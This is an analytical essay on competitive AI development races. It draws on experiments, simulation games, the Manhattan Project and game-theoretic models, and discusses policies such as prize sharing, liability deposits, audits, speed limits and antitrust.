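Experimenters can control what players want and know, which nobody can do with real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people took the roles of competing companies in two-player online races. In each round, safe work moved a player forward one step, while unsafe work moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

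A winner who had worked unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who always worked unsafely, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over a race of average length, a player with a careful opponent could expect 59 points by always working safely. By always working unsafely, the same player could expect about 109 points in the 10 percent group, 49 in the 60 percent group and 12 in the 90 percent group.

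Even so, players in the two riskier groups chose unsafe work about equally often. Their general appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The opponent's last choice was a better predictor. When two players were level, one who had just worked safely had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe work if the opponent had just worked unsafely.

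Nobody in this experiment could dominate anyone, yet modest rewards and a rival who cut corners were enough to produce a race, so a race does not require a desire for power. But the researchers found the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, so other researchers should test it again. Each player also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a disaster they would share with their rivals.

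Role-playing exercises add diplomacy and secrecy. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their AI research, and could keep some of this secret. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

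The teams that played companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement secretly. In almost every game, the organisers explicitly offered the team about to deploy such AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. The organisers then usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

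These results are suggestive, but a game is a poor test of how much people fear death. The players had victory conditions to meet and nothing to lose when they rolled badly. The three organisers also designed the game, ran every session and helped write the paper, and they filled in their standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are better evidence about how secrecy undermines agreements, because a player can gain from secret cheating in a game as well as in reality.

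Running the games also made the organisers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to think that such guarantees for both sides were critical, which in the race model means lowering the loser's loss (e). Their change of view supports the idea that states race largely for security, although it is the judgement of three people who watched others play the role of governments.

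### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that a country can race against a feared rival that is not racing. In June 1942, Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, considers the fear genuine but notes that it also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American work. The Germans decided that a bomb would be too difficult to build and stopped giving it priority at about the time the Americans began their full effort.

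The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but refused to rule it out while any evidence for one remained unexplained. In February, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June, he was referring to the race in the past tense. In November, an Allied scientific mission in Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

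The project carried on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Makhijani found that some officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, without the scientists' knowledge. In March 1944, Joseph Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

Rotblat left at the end of that year, and according to Wellerstein he was the only scientist at Los Alamos to do so once Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, he lists the reasons that colleagues with similar doubts gave for staying. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to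 use their work.

Fear of a worse actor can therefore start a project that other motives keep going. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had a military use for the bomb even without a German rival. But Groves's demand for certainty points to a problem with any plan to end an AI race by showing each side that the other has stopped. He was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists in the spring of 1945, and no inspector could give a government that much proof about a rival's AI.

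## When restraint pays for a self-interested developer

A developer may not need proof that its rivals have stopped for good if it can speed up again as soon as one of them resumes. Premise 5 rules out binding agreements, but competitors can keep an unenforced promise if each would notice a breach and respond quickly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down on these terms.

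### Firms that can change speed at any time

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

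Racing raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits and λ the chance of disaster per year above the threshold, which is constant in the simplest case. If both firms start at the threshold, each is worth the following multiple of its current yearly profit:

racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

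pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing means both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold. It is worth more than racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

The cutoff is higher, at (1 − g)α, for a firm whose rival will race no matter what the firm does. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but is also hurt less by the other's progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get that benefit, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile. The firm can also reduce the danger only while it is still ahead.

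Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the unit of time. If it is ten years, then in one of their examples α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and r is 30 percent, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs in that example are 5 and 10 percent a year.

| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
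| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing |

At 3 percent, both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They accept a 26 percent chance of disaster over ten years in return for faster growth. Everyone else might want them to slow down, but the firms have no reason to seek an agreement. In the model, they lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted harm to others.

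At 9 percent, the firms are in a trust game. Both prefer mutual pacing to a race, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose one firm is a year of full-speed progress ahead and its rival will always race. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it is worth 3.40 times its yearly profit, slightly less than the 3.45 times it would be worth if it raced at once. At 12 percent, the same leader would gain by pacing for a while even against this rival, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

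The firms can hold back without a contract because neither can get far ahead before the other responds. If one speeds up, its rival starts racing almost immediately, and the first firm ends up in a race it likes less than mutual restraint. In a one-time choice, the rival couldn't respond, so a firm that sped up alone would get the full benefit of surprise.

If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous while they wait. At 9 percent, the pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 15 months; otherwise they race on. Faster safety research shortens the pause and lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent a year, so even firms facing a 3 percent danger could pace.

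These results depend on a prize that grows gradually. A firm that is slightly ahead earns slightly more, and no lead lets it dominate its rival permanently, so premise 1 is false in this model. In the repeated version of the RAND model, by contrast, the threat of retaliation weakened as AGI approached. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore fits today's competition between AI companies better than it fits a final race for permanent power.

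### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to race also works only if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that races in secret builds a lead during that time. Its rival can then race too, but cannot close the gap, because both are then going at full speed.

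In the example above, when the danger is 5.5 percent a year, the firms can keep pacing only if progress stays hidden for less than about five months. At 6 percent the limit is about ten months, and at 9 percent it is about six years. Above 10 percent, the firms can keep pacing no matter how long progress stays hidden. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

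Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. A rival needs to know how fast a company is advancing, but not how. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can partly separate the two, since METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk despite the redactions.

Precision is the harder problem. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. An evaluator whose estimates were as rough as METR's might catch a company that tripled its speed, but could take a long time to notice one that went 20 percent faster than it had promised.

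Companies could also publish figures that are easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last would be particularly useful to rivals, since a company that wanted to race in secret would probably have to shift computing power to research first.

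### Two reasons why labs go too fast

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research until their AI surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses its pace once and keeps it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have earned. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps some value of its own, and one also wins a prize three times as large. A lab is more likely to win the prize if its AI surpasses human scientists earlier, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

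Gan distinguishes two reasons why labs go faster than they would if they decided jointly. One is the hazard externality, meaning that a lab's haste also endangers its rivals, whose losses it ignores. The other is the contest incentive, the gain from taking the prize away from someone else.

If one of the three labs takes an extra month, its earnings arrive a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25 percent. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which reduces their expected value by another 2.5 percent. Its own system becomes safer, but the other two labs' systems do not, so the chance of survival rises by only a third as much as if all three had taken the extra month. The lab will therefore delay only if a joint delay would raise the chance of survival by at least about 8.3 percent (3 × 2.75), for example from 25 to 27 percent.

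If the three labs delay together, none falls behind the others and all three systems become safer. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by 0.25 percent, 1/33 of the increase needed when one lab delays alone. The table shows what the labs do in Gan's main scenario.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
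| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest incentive | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule is the one best for the labs themselves, because Gan leaves out everyone else's losses. So even purely selfish labs would take almost four times as long if they could decide together.

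Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two reasons reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

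All these numbers describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the value of a head start so that they would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not that the contest drives real companies.

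Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25 percent risk and a shared rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that difference if it is counted first and 44 percent on average. By the average measure, the hazard externality matters more than the contest. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race when the risk is below about 11.8 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

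The common rule would also nearly stop capability research, and it is hard to imagine any government ordering that for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the result by at most a year, the best such rule would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Suppose one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule alone. The other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This fall is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when all three follow the rule. By the paper's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. The next table compares the payoffs, with a lab's payoff in the race set to 1.

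| | Chance of catastrophe | Careful lab's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| One lab slows down | 57% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| All three slow down | 5.8% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer, but most of the benefit goes to its rivals, and the lab is worse off than if it had kept racing. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again. Such a promise could last if the labs were able to watch and respond to one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a lab that broke it would soon lose the benefit of the others' restraint.

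Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a careful company can also gain by attracting staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, some careful practices help enough with hiring to be in a developer's own interest. Competitors can easily copy such practices, but they would lose time by copying a slowdown.

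Amodei also admits that the leading company has more of this influence and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, improving them does not make up for the danger of racing to superintelligence.

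### Sharing the prize

One way to make restraint worthwhile is to weaken premise 1 by giving the loser part of the prize. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance agreement that whoever succeeds will share the proceeds. The table uses the earlier example, in which an AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and costs 10 to deploy, and a disaster costs each side 100.

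| Loser's share | Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than | Deploying is worthwhile in itself if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

If the loser's share is 0.4, the gap between the thresholds closes, so nobody deploys at an expected loss just to avoid coming second. A share of 0.2 leaves the gap slightly wider than before. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000, the loser's share would have to be about 0.49 to close the gap, almost an equal split.

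Sharing part of the prize has a larger effect in Gan's model. If the prize falls from 50 to 25 percent of the industry's value, the labs cut capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. The results differ because Tan's states expect the rival to deploy anyway, while Gan's labs make their systems safer by taking longer.

Two companies in the same country could agree to share the prize under a contract that a court would enforce, or they could buy shares in each other. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to honor such an agreement. Prize sharing is therefore most practical when the winner would gain only money, which gives actors less reason to race than the other parts of the prize do.

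Publishing all capability research immediately would remove the contest without any payments, but Gan points out that the findings would also reach foreign rivals. An American company that published everything might end its race with other American companies but make the international race closer.

### Making the developer pay for danger

Liability changes premise 3 because it makes an actor count some of the harm it would otherwise ignore. Tan proposes that developers deposit a large sum before deploying AGI, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Developers would have to pay in advance because no one could collect a fine after human extinction.

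The disaster would hurt both sides, but only the one that deploys bears this cost, so it affects the choice between leading and following. In the example with no sharing, a deposit of 200 that the leader loses if its AGI is unsafe raises the value above which leading beats following from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the value above which deployment is worthwhile for the two sides together. Tan's general rule is that the deposit should be twice the harm the disaster would do to each side.

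That formula assumes the leader has only a 20 percent chance of losing its deposit. Under the trigger Tan describes, a developer that deployed without a certificate would lose the money even if its AGI turned out to be safe. A certain loss of 40 would then deter it as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. With certification, a much smaller deposit is therefore enough, as long as the certifier is honest and competent.

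Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. An actor that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose even an enormous deposit, and a government that wanted AGI for itself would have no higher authority to hold its deposit. Deposits are more promising for companies and for disasters that people would survive.

Ordinary lawsuits already give companies some reason to be careful. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability and that a company should remain responsible for harm even if it has complied with the new laws. Amodei adds that liability alone will not ensure safety. The limit on how much a company can lose is a reason to agree with him.

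### Auditing safety or limiting speed

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

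Gan argues that the accord will therefore not slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to take more care, but companies might respond by going faster. If every lab in the model had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, leaving less to serve customers, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common speed rule, the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

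If audits instead made safety research more productive, Gan's labs would lose between a quarter and a third of the gain by racing faster. Drivers might similarly speed if they had better brakes.

The accord might do more in a trust game than it does in Gan's model. Auditors inside every company could reassure each company that the others were not secretly speeding up. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so competitors might never see the evidence that would reassure them.

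Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals that would restrict progress itself. Amodei wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

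Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter, because the company could keep using the previous model for research while it waited.

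The voluntary steps are weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because it seems to give up little by taking them. If a head start is worth what Gan says, a lab racing two equal rivals would lower its chance of winning from 33.3 to 32.6 percent by arriving two weeks late, and to about 31 percent by arriving six weeks late. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed either, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

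### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become instead of how fast developers may use it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI labs would agree on these limits and need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

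This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, which capability must not pass until safety has caught up. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that rises can still slow developers, as the threshold does in the model. But it only works if someone other than the developer decides when it may rise, because a company that judges its own safeguards can approve the next step whenever a competitor gets too close.

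The limits also need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of about one in ten, its perplexity is about 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies already track it during the first stage of training, so reporting it would take little extra work.

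Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would have serious drawbacks. Perplexity does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also manipulate it. A developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so the race would continue.

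Any common rule faces this problem to some degree. A cap on computing power would lead companies to compete harder on algorithms, and a cap on the use of AI in research would lead them to argue about which work counts as research. A combination of measures would be harder to evade, but inspectors would have more to check. The exchange between the two companies has at least made some progress visible, because both have published figures that labs rarely share.

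### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Premise 5 may hold partly because the law makes agreements risky. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

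Some of the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model would need no agreement, since each firm watches the other and responds. American courts usually treat such independent reactions differently from an agreement. But firms that want to move from a race to mutual restraint may have to tell each other what they intend, which creates legal risk.

Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Slower research leaves more computing power for customers in the short run, but they wait longer for better models. The US Department of Justice allows a similar distinction in its guidance, which calls for weighing the benefits and harms of certain joint research ventures and standards instead of condemning them automatically. Gan warns that the model has no prices, so it cannot prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The accord's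 plan for the companies to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

A law would make a private agreement unnecessary, but it raises a different objection. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

The models partly support this charge. In Gan's scenario, a common rule more than triples each lab's payoff, and the risk is 53 percent when two labs race, compared with 75 percent when three do. Established companies would therefore gain from rules that kept newcomers out, and the danger might fall as well. But the common rule raises the labs' payoffs mainly by making them more likely to survive, while the prize stays the same. So the fact that a company would profit from a rule is poor evidence that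 the rule is useless.

How a rule affects competitors depends on its design. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would mainly hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up. Lawmakers worried about regulatory capture could therefore prefer the waiting period and lighten audits for companies far behind the frontier.

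### Restraint when China is not bound

An American law or a deal between American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half their speed while Chinese companies continue at the old pace. The lead would disappear after a year, or after two years if restrictions on chip exports slowed the Chinese companies by a quarter. It might last somewhat longer because followers learn from the leader's models and would have less to copy.

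Amodei supports talks with China on AI safety and welcomes a hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents, but he also wants to keep export controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer to those who fear China is that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On this view, the lead is useful because American companies can use the extra time to work on safety.

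That works while the lead lasts. Afterwards, restraint depends on whether China would also hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety does. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government that believed the winner would gain lasting control would be less willing to wait than a firm that risked only some of its profits.

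Each government would also need to know what the other was doing. American companies can let the same evaluators into their offices, and courts can punish companies that lie. Neither government is likely to give foreign inspectors that kind of access to its most advanced projects. Outsiders may be able to see large data centres and shipments of chips, but they cannot easily tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training the next model.

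Tan recommends combining verification with a share of the prize, because inspection alone could provoke a rush to deploy near the end of the race. A guaranteed share would give the trailing country a reason to wait, provided it believed the winner would still honour the guarantee.
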